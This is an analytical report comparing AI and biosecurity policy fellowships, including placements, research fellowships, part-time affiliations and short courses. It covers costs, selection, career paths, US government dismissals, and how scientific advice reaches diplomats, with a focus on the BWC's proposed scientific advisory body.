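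The stipend comes to about $50 an hour for roughly 100 hours of work. If FAS counts the four-day retreat in California towards those hours, it would take up almost a third of them, and fellows also have a closing event in Washington. The remaining time is enough to write one well-researched memo, but hardly enough to follow it through an agency's rule-making. The Polymath fellowship lasts longer and doesn't require a set product like the memo, so its fellows have more chances to return to the same officials and less pressure to ask them for anything specific.

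FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for the current round. AI had been in the news all summer, and the fellowship takes five hours a week, so fellows do not have to leave their jobs. The figure is therefore good evidence of interest in AI policy, but much weaker evidence that thousands of people want a career in it.

Horizon runs an online Career Accelerator from September to May for people who cannot move to Washington yet. Its intended users include professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research and try out an affiliation with a Washington organisation (Horizon, 2026). Horizon directs anyone who mainly wants a full-time post to its main fellowship.

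Despite its name, the Council on Strategic Risks' *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* is a short course spread over a long period. Between November 2025 and July 2026, fellows had six 90-minute classes, two scenario exercises and a day of strategy games about superintelligence and the military. The programme was for US citizens with around ten years or more of experience, who did not need to be AI specialists. The call for applications mentions no stipend, and fellows could easily fit the programme around a job.

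Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy also uses the title "fellowship" for a similar program. Its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* consisted of Friday sessions for congressional staff from 20 March to 1 May 2026, with a certificate at the end.

The people who attend these courses often have better access to decisions than any technical fellow, even one who spends a year in government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs a course on AI and nuclear weapons that includes technical training near San Francisco. The 26 participants in the first cohort included staff from the State Department, NATO's nuclear policy directorate and the UN's disarmament office (IST, *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*, 2026). Some participants draft common messages for national delegations to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

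IST therefore teaches technology to people who already work near the negotiations, the reverse of GCSP's approach. They don't need an introduction to the diplomats, and they will still be in their posts when the next draft arrives. But a short course can't make someone an AI researcher. If a dispute is about whether a particular inspection method would work, a graduate may recognise that the question is hard but still need an expert to answer it.

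### Beyond the US government

None of the three placement programmes can put a fellow in a UN body or another country's foreign ministry. TechCongress places fellows in Congress, the Rapid Response programme places them in the executive branch, and Horizon places them in both and in Washington think tanks. The closest placement to diplomacy is the State Department, which has hosted Horizon fellows.

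WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship* advertised an earlier one-time, twelve-month programme at $190,000, with the US State Department among the possible hosts. TechCongress's *AI Security Fellowship*, now closed to applicants, placed people in federal agencies to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A fellowship created to carry out one president's order may not survive the next election, so an organiser should give each host a second reason to want a fellow.

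Britain has several research fellowships, including GovAI's and the London option at IAPS. The *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* offers ten weeks in Cambridge and £10,000 for work on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, with tracks in governance and technical safety. On the continent, the Talos Network offers mentoring, career coaching and contacts in European institutions, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026).

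Full-time placements for technical people in European or Asian foreign ministries, or in UN bodies, are much harder to find. They may be more common than they look, since a ministry can borrow a scientist from a university without calling it a fellowship or advertising it in English. But a biologist in Nairobi or Jakarta who wants to work on the BWC has no obvious equivalent of Horizon to apply to. IAPS can employ people remotely in many countries, but its subject is AI. Placing more experts in the US government also does little to help small diplomatic missions in Geneva.

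### The forms compared

| Programme and form | Length | Pay | Host | Seniority | Daily work | Access to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (placement) | 6 or 12 months, renewable | $78,000 to $190,000+ a year | Agency, Congress or think tank | Recent graduates to senior managers | Set by the host | Direct in government, indirect in a think tank |
| TechCongress (placement) | 10 or 12 months | $78,000 or $100,600 a year | Member or committee of Congress | 2–6 years, or 8+ | Bills, hearings, letters, advice to staff | Direct, but varies with the office |
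| AI Rapid Response (placement) | Not stated | $170,000 to $250,000+ | Executive branch office | 2–6+ years, or 10–15+ | AI security | Direct |
| GovAI (research) | 3 months | £12,000 or $21,000 in total | GovAI | Undergraduates to senior professionals | Own research project | Through publications and contacts |
| IAPS (research) | 3 months, often extended | $18,000 or $24,000 in total, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | IAPS or a partner | Early career to former senior officials | Research or practical policy projects | Through publications and contacts |
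| FAS (affiliation) | 5 months, 5 hours a week | $5,000 in total | FAS | Early to mid-career | One memo and a plan for its adoption | Through introductions |
| Polymath (affiliation) | 2 years, part-time | Perhaps $20,000 to $30,000 a year | GCSP | Mostly professors | Courses, events, papers | Through repeated contact with officials |
| Council on Strategic Risks (short course) | Ten dates over 8 months | None mentioned | None | About 10+ years | Classes and exercises | Only through the fellow's own job |

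### How to spend $460,000

Suppose an organiser has $460,000 and must choose between full-time placements and part-time affiliations. A mid-level Horizon fellow receives up to $153,000 a year in salary, benefits and allowances, so the money would pay for three one-year placements. A Polymath fellow probably costs $40,000 for two years, so the same money would pay for eleven affiliates and leave $20,000 for travel. Neither figure includes the organiser's staff, and eleven affiliates would need more staff support than three full-time fellows.

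Both options provide about the same amount of expert time, so the organiser is choosing whether to concentrate it in a few people or spread it across many. Three people working full-time for a year provide roughly 700 working days. If each affiliate gives 29 days a year, as in the earlier estimate for a professor, eleven affiliates provide 638 days over two years.

If the goal is to move technical people into policy careers, the organiser should fund the three placements. Government employers want evidence that a candidate can write a memo on a short deadline, deal with a difficult superior and judge which disagreements are worth pursuing, and people learn this by doing the job every day. A placed fellow also leaves with colleagues who can vouch for them and who hear about vacancies early. An affiliate spends only 58 days among policy people over two years, and has less reason to change careers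 because they have a secure job to go back to.

The larger number of affiliates does matter. If two of the three placed fellows stayed in policy, only two of the eleven affiliates would have to change careers to match that result. But affiliations attract people because they can keep their present jobs, so even two would be surprising. If nearly every applicant asks how the fellowship will fit around teaching, the organiser has advertised the wrong form of fellowship. A later sign of the same mismatch is that the fellows are satisfied and have written some good papers, but none has moved into policy.

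For people who are unsure whether they want a policy career, a three-month research fellowship may be a better first step. At GovAI's Washington rate, $460,000 would cover 21 such fellowships, excluding supervision. Some fellows would discover that they dislike the work, and finding that out in three months costs much less than finding it out in a year.

Informing a negotiation, by contrast, can require a wider range of expertise. In the talks on autonomous weapons, experts have two years to develop an instrument. Delegates may need to know about image recognition one week, the testing of military software the next, and later how far an operator can supervise a machine. Three placed fellows can't cover all these subjects, but eleven affiliates could, and their two-year terms would match the length of the talks.

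But they would have to use their time differently from a typical affiliate. Five hours every week is of little use to a delegation with one urgent question in March and ten in August. If the experts meet for ten days a year, an affiliate could attend every day and still have nineteen days for preparation and calls. The organiser should put the meeting dates in the contract and get the fellow's employer to agree to them.

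The one good reason to choose a placement instead is that a technical fellow in the team that drafts a country's negotiating instructions could achieve more than several experts at the talks. An organiser who can get such a placement should take it, preferably with a government that has influence in the negotiation and few experts of its own. One placement at Horizon's rate and seven affiliates would cost $433,000, leaving $27,000 for travel.

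A fellow placed anywhere else is likely to lose touch with the negotiation. The host has its own deadlines and gives the fellow urgent domestic work, so after six months the fellow can be valued in the office but out of contact with delegates. The organiser can do little by then, because the host directs the work. It is better for the organiser and the host to agree in writing, before the fellow starts, how many weeks the fellow will spend on the talks and whether the fellow may attend them.

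## Selecting fellows, training them and moving them into lasting posts

An organiser who selects senior scientists will mostly get advice from them, while one who selects people early in their careers is more likely to produce new officials. A well-known professor can get a meeting with an ambassador, and can tell a ministry that its draft is wrong without worrying about the next job, but has little reason to leave tenure, a laboratory and students to become a civil servant. A biologist who finished a doctorate two years ago gives up much less by moving, but a delegate who hears a warning from an unknown 28-year-old will want to know which senior people agree.

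Younger fellows do better in placements than in affiliations, where they speak only for themselves. In a placement, they speak for a senator or an agency and can draw on that office's authority.

Age only roughly predicts who will change careers, so it helps to ask candidates what they would have to give up. A researcher whose contract ends next summer may move more readily than a doctoral student who has just accepted an academic post. A 45-year-old engineer with savings may find it easier than either. Horizon has added a senior level for people like that engineer. According to its call for applications, reposted by Binghamton University, senior fellows would lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. They start in summer 2027, so nobody knows yet how many will stay in government.

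### Testing depth, motivation and clarity

Most programmes look for technical depth, an interest in policy and an ability to explain. TechCongress starts with anonymous applications, and applicants remove their names even from their publication lists. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a technical panel scores each application on motivation, qualifications and skill at explaining technology. The best candidates have a 20-minute interview, then a 45-minute one, and staff check references before making offers. Anonymity helps people without famous employers, but it makes the quality of applicants' research harder to look up, so selection depends more on the interviews and references.

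Deciding who counts as technical has become harder. Khan (2026) recalls in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress at first simply looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since taken journalists, economists and public health researchers, and Khan reports that congressional offices were eager to have them. Horizon accepts coursework or serious self-study as evidence of expertise.

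A programme on catastrophic risk should be stricter about expertise, at least for some of its places. An economist who can help a congressional office with AI and employment cannot tell a delegation whether a laboratory could hide a certain experiment from inspectors. Before recruiting, the organiser could write one question that the fellow must be able to answer without help, and have a specialist ask it at the interview.

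Interest in policy is the easiest quality to fake. TechCongress asks applicants for an essay on motivation and for plans to use the fellowship in a particular career, and any applicant can now get a fluent essay from a language model. TechCongress doesn't ban this, and Khan says that reviewers notice when applicants use AI for the personal questions, but reviewers can't know how many cases they miss. A candidate's past actions are better evidence. Someone who has answered a public consultation or attended a committee hearing in their free time has given time to policy work before anyone offered to pay for it.

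AAAS tests how well its semi-finalists can explain an issue by giving them one week to write a one-page memo. They choose from several topics set by the selection committee, according to AAAS's *The STPF Application*. They then have a half-hour video interview with seven or eight policy professionals. In their companion guide to the interview, also titled *The STPF Application*, Rowland and Hartman warn candidates to be ready to justify the memo. AI can now draft a competent page in seconds, so the panel learns more from the defence than from the memo. Horizon also sets a short work test and pays applicants for it, which is fairer to people who have to take time off.

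The panel can easily add a question about something just outside the candidate's field, to see whether the candidate admits to not knowing the answer. Officials will ask fellows such questions every week, and a confident wrong answer can end up in a minister's speech.

### Who decides, and how a text gets through

Scientists new to government tend to overrate the politicians they have heard of. Victoria Houed, a software engineer and product manager before her TechCongress fellowship, found that rank and committee seats counted for more than good ideas. She told Roll Call that she arrived knowing only what she had seen in the news, where the people loudest on social media got the attention. Those people usually weren't the ones with power over decisions.

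Fellows need to learn who controls a decision so that they don't spend their time persuading the wrong person. In Congress, a member of the committee handling a bill can change its wording before most members have read it, while a more famous colleague on another committee has to ask for a favour. In Geneva, a fellow might spend months persuading a diplomat whose instructions come from an official in the capital. Fellows can practise on a live decision by listing who drafts the text, who can object to it, who signs it and when, then using the gaps in the list to decide whom to meet next.

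Fellows also have to get used to other people changing their sentences. Scientists can refuse a change to their own papers, but a government text belongs to an office, and every other office with a stake in it can usually object before it goes out, a process that officials call clearing. A foreign ministry's paper on engineered viruses might pass from the drafter to the lawyers, the trade department, the health ministry and the mission in Geneva. Any of them may cut a sentence, and the scientist's most important caveat is easy to cut because it makes the text longer and less certain. An experienced drafter decides early which few words the text needs to remain true, and accepts changes to the rest.

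In Congress, much of this happens through amendments. TechCongress' *What is the process of amending a bill?* describes them as perhaps the biggest influence on a bill and often the least publicised. A fellow who first reads a bill when it comes up for a final vote is probably too late to change it.

TechCongress spends the first part of its three-week orientation on these mechanics, with workshops on floor procedure, committee jurisdiction, memos, oversight letters and investigations. Fellows then visit universities, companies and civil society groups to hear their views on the same disputes. Horizon's training covers similar material remotely and part-time from January to March, and ends with a weekend in Washington. Its fellows keep their old jobs during those months, so they can learn what policy work involves before they resign.

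### The one-page brief

A policy brief reverses the order of a journal article. MIT Communication Lab's *Policy Memo* puts the main point first, followed by background, evidence, and conclusions with a specific plan for carrying them out. The memo should fit on one page that a policymaker can use to make a decision. If the writer offers several options, the memo should give the advantages and drawbacks of each.

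Nick Sinai gives similar advice in Harvard Kennedy School's *Interview Nick Sinai HKS Adjunct Lecturer*. He says memo writers should assume the reader knows nothing about the subject and make clear whether the memo asks for a decision, provides a briefing or proposes something new. He also wants memos to be "painfully short".

Suppose a delegation asks a biologist whether to support a proposal that would require companies to check the orders they receive for synthetic DNA. The biologist's first draft will probably open with how DNA synthesis works. A more useful draft opens by advising the delegation to support the proposal but ask that it also cover desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. It then explains the danger in two sentences, names the states likely to object in another, and ends the page with wording the delegate could read out. The chemistry goes in an annex, which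 the delegate may not read.

### Saying how sure you are

The caution that protects scientists from error can make their advice useless to officials. "It depends" is often true, but it is little help to an official who has to vote that afternoon. Leaving out the uncertainty is worse, because an official who discovers it later may not ask for advice again.

Giving probabilities as numbers helps, because people interpret words like "likely" very differently. American intelligence analysts use a scale that defines it as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. In a brief, a fellow can give a range, state how good the evidence behind it is, and name the finding that would change it. The fellow should also separate disputes about facts from disputes about how much risk to accept. For example, a virologist can estimate the chance that an experiment produces a more contagious virus, but the government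 should decide whether the experiment is worth that risk.

Sometimes fellows will have no estimate to give, because the question is outside their field. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon discusses this in Schneider's 2026 interview *Doing Big Things in Policy*, saying that policy work takes both ambition and humility. He finds that some academics are so humble that they never apply. For example, they want to know the full answer on China policy before seeking a job that involves advising on it.

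Zwetsloot argues in *You’re probably underestimating what you can contribute* that outsiders cannot tell what they need to learn until they arrive. At first, they need to recognise the gaps in their knowledge and find people who can fill them. A colleague who had been a fellow in Congress told him that a staffer's job was to "mobilize expertise" rather than to be the expert. This is good advice for a specialist, since an office with one scientist will send that person every scientific question it gets.

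Zwetsloot also sees people fail in the opposite way. They come to serve, wait for instructions and spend two years answering whatever comes in, without changing anything. He asks them what they want to be different when they leave. He relies on his experience of running a programme and has an interest in encouraging applicants, but his warning fits how placed fellows describe their days. His advice needs some care in Geneva, where a fellow who arrives with a fixed personal goal can look like a lobbyist.

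### What the Existential Risk Alliance learned in 2023

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) published its mistakes after its 2023 summer research fellowship, an eight-week programme in Cambridge for 24 researchers. Fellows could attend 34 talks, workshops and question sessions, beginning with a two-day introduction to the study of existential risk. Afterwards, they rated the knowledge they had gained at an average of 8.4 out of 10, the events at 7.7 and their gains in research skills at 7.1.

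Poor organisation explains much of the score for events. ERA often arranged them at the last minute and put them in a calendar without clearly announcing them. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation.

The score for research skills is harder to improve. Many fellows wanted training in methods for their own projects, but a shared workshop was of limited use because their projects required different methods. Studying treaties, for example, takes different methods from studying the theory of AI agents. Fellows with broad projects got more from the programme than those with narrow ones, and the introduction helped newcomers most.

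ERA had planned to move from teaching to networking over the weeks, but this mostly didn't happen. August was a bad month for events, and by then fellows wanted the time for their research. Many fellows rated contact with one another as the most important part of the fellowship.

These scores measure satisfaction in a small group, so they can't show whether anyone became better at research, let alone at policy. They are still useful for planning. An organiser should book meetings with officials for the first half of a fellowship, before the fellows' own deadlines fill their time, and pay for individual help with methods instead of another lecture. A policy programme would also need a different syllabus from ERA's, which had only a few sessions that dealt directly with governments, including one on negotiation by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO.

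ERA invited speakers who disagreed about basic questions and told fellows that it had no official position on most of them. This practice is worth copying unchanged, because fellows who have heard only one view of AI risk will struggle to respond to sceptical delegates.

### Matching fellows with hosts

Placement programmes act as brokers, but the job search is otherwise ordinary. TechCongress sets up interviews with offices that have asked for a fellow, and uses its contacts to reach other offices that interest its fellows. Horizon also comments on applications and helps its fellows prepare for interviews, and most of them get more than one offer.

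AAAS concentrates much of the process for federal agencies in one "finalist week", when finalists and host offices interview each other. A former fellow writing for AAAS began that week in 2024 with only two interviews arranged, and spent extra time contacting other offices to explain why they should consider another candidate. This may be unfair to able scientists who dislike approaching strangers, although the job itself often requires it.

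Polymath fellows skip this step because GCSP hosts them. GCSP could add a modest version of it by pairing each fellow with a diplomatic mission that has no scientists on its staff and letting either side decline the pairing.

An unexpected placement can still be a good match. Houed had not planned to work for the Speaker, but the job let her support every technology issue that passed through the House, as she wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A match is poor when the host just wanted extra help and has, for example, a microbiologist answering routine letters, or when the manager who asked for the fellow has left and nobody else knows what the fellow should be doing.

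A host institution can sound relevant even when the fellow's office does unrelated work. In 2026 the US government placed three of its Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who join federal agencies for a year, in the State Department. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* lists all three in Consular Affairs, which issues passports and helps Americans abroad. Improving passport services is worthwhile, but a fellow hoping to work on arms control would need a different office.

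Candidates can learn a lot by asking the host what its last fellow was doing after three months, who will read their memos and which meetings they can attend. Those interested in weapons should also ask about secrecy. TechCongress warns that committees whose work requires security clearances may be reluctant to take fellows, and those committees may matter most to someone working on catastrophic risk.

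### From fellowship to job

The last month of a fellowship is too late to start looking for a job. TechCongress gathers each class halfway through the fellowship to discuss the search, and later provides a career coach. Around the midpoint, fellows should also ask their host whether it has both a vacancy and the money to fill it, since even an office whose staff think highly of a fellow may have neither.

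Some fellows do move into permanent government jobs. According to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, 30 of the first 123 people the program placed had become full-time congressional staff, though not necessarily in the offices that hosted them. Kumar Garg, whom Schneider interviewed alongside Zwetsloot, worked in government on a fellowship of about $40,000 a year before moving to a government salary. He had proposed a fellowship to the government himself instead of waiting for one to be advertised. Houed went from Congress to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy, and in 2025 helped start a nonprofit that aims to make government more effective.

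Think tanks offer a second route, and they want to see published work. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), a newsletter on policy careers, advises interns to decide which job they want and then produce the kind of writing it involves. A policy brief or blog post may get someone into a think tank, while almost every policy employer values a good memo. The same advice suits fellows, but most of what they write in a government office is confidential, so those who might want a think-tank job should ask early for permission to publish something.

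Other fellows go back to research and continue to advise, which is the normal outcome for a Polymath fellow. For this to work, the university has to allow the time, perhaps a day a month, and at least one official has to know what the scientist can help with. Diplomats commonly change posts every three or four years, so a former fellow who doesn't meet their successors will soon have no contacts still working on the subject.

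In her *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article, Houed blames technologists' departures from government on weak management, unclear career paths, too few chances to keep up their technical skills and a lack of community. Her remedies include rotating technologists between government jobs that use technology in different ways. Loss of skills is a particular problem in AI, where someone who left research two years ago has missed several generations of models. An AI adviser might need to spend a month a year back in a research group to keep their advice useful.

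### Pay, clearances and passports

Pay can fall when a fellowship ends. A Horizon fellow receiving $130,000 may find that the office they want to join pays less, and they should know this before making financial commitments such as a lease. Garg recalls a friend in finance who couldn't understand why important work paid so little. Garg suggests finding colleagues who value the work, which is good for morale but doesn't help with expenses such as childcare.

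Security clearances can delay a fellow's move into a government post. According to the Washington Center, a Secret clearance takes three to six months on average, a Top Secret clearance six to twelve, and the most sensitive access with a polygraph test twelve to eighteen or more. US intelligence agencies carry out the checks after making a conditional job offer, according to their *Security Clearance Process*. A fellow who gets such an offer in the final month of the fellowship could therefore wait a year without a salary.

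Organisers can plan for the months between a job offer and a security clearance. Participants in Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator can apply for funding of up to $100,000, according to its newsletter, with a proposal of up to about 1,000 words. The money is meant for people moving into AI policy, but a fellowship could use a similar fund to support fellows while they wait for clearance. A temporary placement at a think tank would also help.

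Nationality rules exclude some good candidates. TechCongress accepts US citizens and some immigrants who came to the country as children. White House Fellows must be citizens, and those with a second nationality must be eligible for a top-secret clearance, according to the White House Fellows Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many AI researchers and biologists in American laboratories are foreign citizens. A think tank or a programme in London is usually more realistic for them than a federal agency.

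Foreign ministries mostly hire their own citizens as diplomats, and they hire generalists. The State Department is unusual in having a steady supply of scientists. By 2023, it had taken AAAS fellows for more than 40 years, according to AAAS's *Sep Oct 2023 Fellowship Focus* (2023).

UN bodies also have few suitable posts, so organisers who promise fellows careers in international diplomacy should be able to name specific ones. The Geneva office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has only about four staff, and years can pass without a vacancy. The UN's entry examination for young professionals is open to people aged 32 or under from countries underrepresented on the UN's staff, which rules out most experienced scientists. A biologist who wants to work on the convention may have a better chance through a national health or defence ministry that sends experts to its meetings.

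### When a government dismisses its technologists

A change of government can end both a fellowship and the job meant to follow it. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme began in 2012, and President Obama made it permanent by executive order in 2015. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the programme's fellows along with other short-term and probationary workers, according to FedScoop, which cited a WIRED report. The programme survived, but this did not help fellows who had left other jobs to join it. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, also lost 18F, a team of technologists.

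Trump closed another route into government when he ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme by executive order. The programme had brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service since 1978. After the order, agencies dismissed hundreds of the fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025).

These dismissals were part of much larger cuts. Employment at science-related federal agencies fell by almost 118,000 between September 2024 and February 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026). The National Science Foundation lost about a third of its staff. Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* counts 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left between December 2024 and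 the end of 2025. The government classifies most of those departures as voluntary, though the Partnership argues many left because they feared dismissal, disagreed with policy or took a buyout.

The same administration then began recruiting technologists again. The 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows of 2026 went to ten agencies. Three joined the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, and two joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's centre for testing AI models.

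A larger scheme, Tech Force, started in December 2025 and offers two-year posts, with a planned first group of about 1,000. FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios touts 'incredible' interest in Tech Force* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest. Neither figure counts people hired. Even if every post were filled, the first group would be only a tenth of the number of doctorate-holders who left, and Tech Force is aimed at people early in their careers.

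Amy Paris, who had worked for the US Digital Service, asked what the recruits would do differently from the services they were replacing. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, pointed out at the hearing that NIST had fired more than 400 people. Kratsios called the cuts and the recruitment separate issues and defended both. But they are linked for a scientist deciding whether to leave a secure job, because the people who cut the earlier posts also control the new ones.

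AAAS fellowships continued through all this, probably on a smaller scale in the agencies. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025) lists a class of 148 for 2025–26, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. An earlier guide, MIT Communication Lab's *AAAS STPF Applicant Statement*, gives the usual numbers as about 150 new executive branch fellows and 30 in Congress. If both sources count fellows the same way, the agencies took about a third fewer than usual and Congress took slightly more. The totals don't show how many earlier fellows lost their placements during 2025.

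Agencies still host fellows. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists staff assigned for 2026–27 to the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments, NIST and the National Institutes of Health, among others. It does not list USAID, the foreign aid agency that the administration dismantled in 2025. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that AAAS had also added places in think tanks, other nonprofits and companies, and a group of AI fellows for the legislative branch. These additions make the programme less dependent on agencies under the president's control.

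A permanent federal post offers less job security than it used to. In June 2026 the White House moved about 8,000 federal workers into Schedule Policy/Career, a category of employees whom agencies can dismiss much more easily, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). The change could affect former fellows, because these fellowships prepare people for policy jobs.

Organisers can't prevent any of this, but they can decide how much of the loss falls on fellows. A nonprofit that pays its fellows directly can keep paying them after a host sends them home if it holds a few months' salary in reserve. It should also have a second host in mind, preferably in another branch of government or outside government. A researcher whose university offers unpaid leave should take it, and resign only once the new permanent job has started.

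## Working with diplomats

Negotiations on biological weapons or military AI need scientists who know which terms a government could accept, and diplomats who can tell when a definition makes no technical sense. Few programmes teach both groups together. Others bring scientists to Geneva to learn diplomacy, or give diplomats short courses on the technology.

### Scientists who learn diplomacy

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs runs the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship for early-career scientists from the Global South. Over three months in 2025, fellows attended five online workshops on biosecurity diplomacy and visited Geneva in August, while the Biological Weapons Convention working group was meeting. The office received more than 2,400 applications from over 100 countries and chose 20 people, each from a different country.

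In Geneva the fellows talked to people who work on the convention, but they did not negotiate. Their three months were short compared with a Polymath fellow's two years, and 20 visitors cannot all stay in touch with the same few delegates. They may be more useful at home. In a country with few biosecurity specialists, a ministry that needs a biologist to read a draft may know nobody else who has seen a BWC meeting.

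Some former fellows stay involved (four of the eight people on the 2025 selection jury had been fellows the year before), but UNODA's account of the programme mentions no task for fellows after the visit. A task with a deadline would help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, set one for a similar group in 2026. According to NTI's *Applications Open*, people with less than five years' experience would prepare together from July, spend about a week in Britain in late October and produce public material, such as opinion articles and explainer videos, by December. The UN could set a similar deadline but ask each fellow to write a one-page brief for their country's mission in Geneva, which would help a negotiation more than a video and give the fellow a reason to meet the mission's staff.

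### Diplomats who learn the technology

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, runs the Women in AI Fellowship, a one-week course for diplomats. It began in 2024 with 20 places, half of them fully sponsored, and gave developing countries priority for sponsorship. UNIDIR's *Call for Applications* says the course is for women because they make up only about a third of the diplomats accredited to arms control and disarmament forums.

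The course ran from 8 to 12 June 2026 and took 33 diplomats from 32 countries and one regional organisation. They studied how AI works, where its biases come from, its military uses, the law of war, and attempts to govern AI. They also played through exercises on governing military AI and visited CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. After five days, a diplomat can probably ask a good question about a targeting system, such as how it performs on images unlike those its developers trained it on, but learning to judge the answer takes longer.

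UNIDIR (2026) reports more than 200 applications from 100 countries and very positive feedback, though participants gave that feedback before using the training. Follow-up consists mainly of contact with other fellows. The 2026 group had lunch with women from earlier years, and the first call for applications also promised online meetings with a network of researchers on gender and technology.

The Simon Institute, the Geneva think tank that narrowed its work to AI in 2023, teaches diplomats about frontier AI. It has given a three-part series of briefings to missions in Geneva and courses in English and French to missions in New York. Its staff demonstrate AI systems live and brief diplomats on narrower subjects, such as control over the computing power that advanced AI needs. They also cover the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

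The institute's follow-up is more directly tied to negotiations than UNIDIR's. According to Digital Watch, it advises individual officials in private and has run workshops for negotiators working on particular UN texts. During the 2024 talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, it commented on successive drafts. A diplomat can take a general course and come back months later for help with a difficult paragraph in a draft. The institute also makes policy recommendations, so a diplomat should ask which parts of a briefing are settled science and which are the institute's opinion.

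Courses for diplomats have to be repeated because the people who take them change posts. Before the 2022 BWC review conference, several organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how governments get scientific advice. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of the delegates in the room had taken that training, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and the inexperience was obvious in some of the speeches. Scientists change fields less often than diplomats change posts, so a former fellow who has followed a negotiation for six years may remember why delegates rejected an idea that a new diplomat is about to propose.

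### From a private briefing to agreed text

Advice usually passes through five stages on its way into an international text, though it can skip some of them or go round twice.

Work with diplomats starts with a private briefing, where they can ask basic questions without revealing to other delegations how little their own side knows. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), translating technical issues in this way makes disputes over them negotiable. NTI is one of the organisations offering this help, so it has an interest in saying so, but delegates can hardly bargain over a proposal they do not understand.

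Someone then puts the idea into an informal paper, which has no official status and commits no government. A rushed paper can do harm. In February 2026 Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the BWC working group, circulated one on the proposed scientific advisory body. It looked hastily compiled, lacked some key parts and confused delegates. By the afternoon Meyer was calling it an aid to that evening's discussion rather than a text to negotiate, and the discussion achieved little. A specialist with an hour to read the paper beforehand might have noticed the gaps.

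Next, the diplomat asks their government for instructions. At the same session, the French delegation could not yet accept four linked paragraphs because it was waiting to hear from Paris. Delegates adopted the paragraphs the following day. Outside experts rarely see this stage, but they can influence it by giving the diplomat a short brief to forward, and a fellow placed in the right ministry may help write the instructions.

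A formal working paper is a proposal made in a government's name. Scientists can draft one, but a state has to submit it, and early. When the August 2026 session opened, states had submitted only one, from Iran, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. By then delegates were changing the draft under negotiation through spoken proposals and small groups, so a scientist bringing a ten-page paper would have been too late.

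The last stage is agreeing on the wording. The BWC working group highlights text in yellow once delegates have accepted it in informal talks, and in green once they have accepted it in a formal meeting. Delegates sometimes object in the formal meeting to text already marked yellow. On the first day of the August session, a delegate objected to the first yellow paragraph, and several other yellow paragraphs also met objections. CBW Events reports that Meyer asked delegations why they could not accept words they had already accepted in private.

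| Stage | Where an expert can help | What only states decide |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Explaining the science, correcting a false assumption | Whether to take up the idea |
| Informal paper | Drafting it, or checking it for gaps | Whether to circulate it and to whom |
| Instructions from the capital | Writing a brief that the diplomat can forward | The national position and the room for compromise |
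| Formal working paper | Writing the technical parts | Whether to submit it |
| Agreed text | Checking that a late change would still work in practice | The final wording |

### A scientific advisory body for the BWC

Members of the BWC have wanted a more systematic way to follow new science since at least 1980. They review developments at conferences held every five years, and for some years they also held annual expert meetings. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, found many faults with those meetings, including that members fixed the topics up to five years in advance and that non-specialists did too much of the talking. The International Science Council (2025) similarly complains that the convention has relied on improvised panels and occasional submissions from national delegations.

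UNIDIR worked on a remedy with the German government and the BWC's support office before the 2022 review conference. For *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) examined 20 comparable advisory bodies, interviewed 19 experts and surveyed the convention's members. Of the 42 states that replied, 39 supported a systematic review of science. States disagreed about who should take part, with 23 preferring a limited number of experts and 12 preferring a body open to every state. Revill and colleagues suggested combining the two models. They also warned that the 42 replies could not represent all 183 members.

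At least 14 states, including Russia, Iran, the United States and the United Kingdom, had submitted working papers on the subject over the previous decade. In 2022 the conference decided to develop an advisory mechanism and asked the new working group to recommend how to do it.

The design that followed combines the two models. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would discuss the science in broad terms. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people, drawn from that group, would do the detailed work. Members could also set up temporary groups on narrow questions. The experts would serve as individuals, usually for three years, and would have no power over policy. The draft would also add three staff to the support office, nearly doubling its size.

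The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, and members added a session in February, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Delegates then agreed that a temporary group should normally have 60 days' notice of its first meeting, but that its members could shorten this for urgent matters. They also agreed to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from members' regular contributions, so that experts from poor countries would not have to find sponsors.

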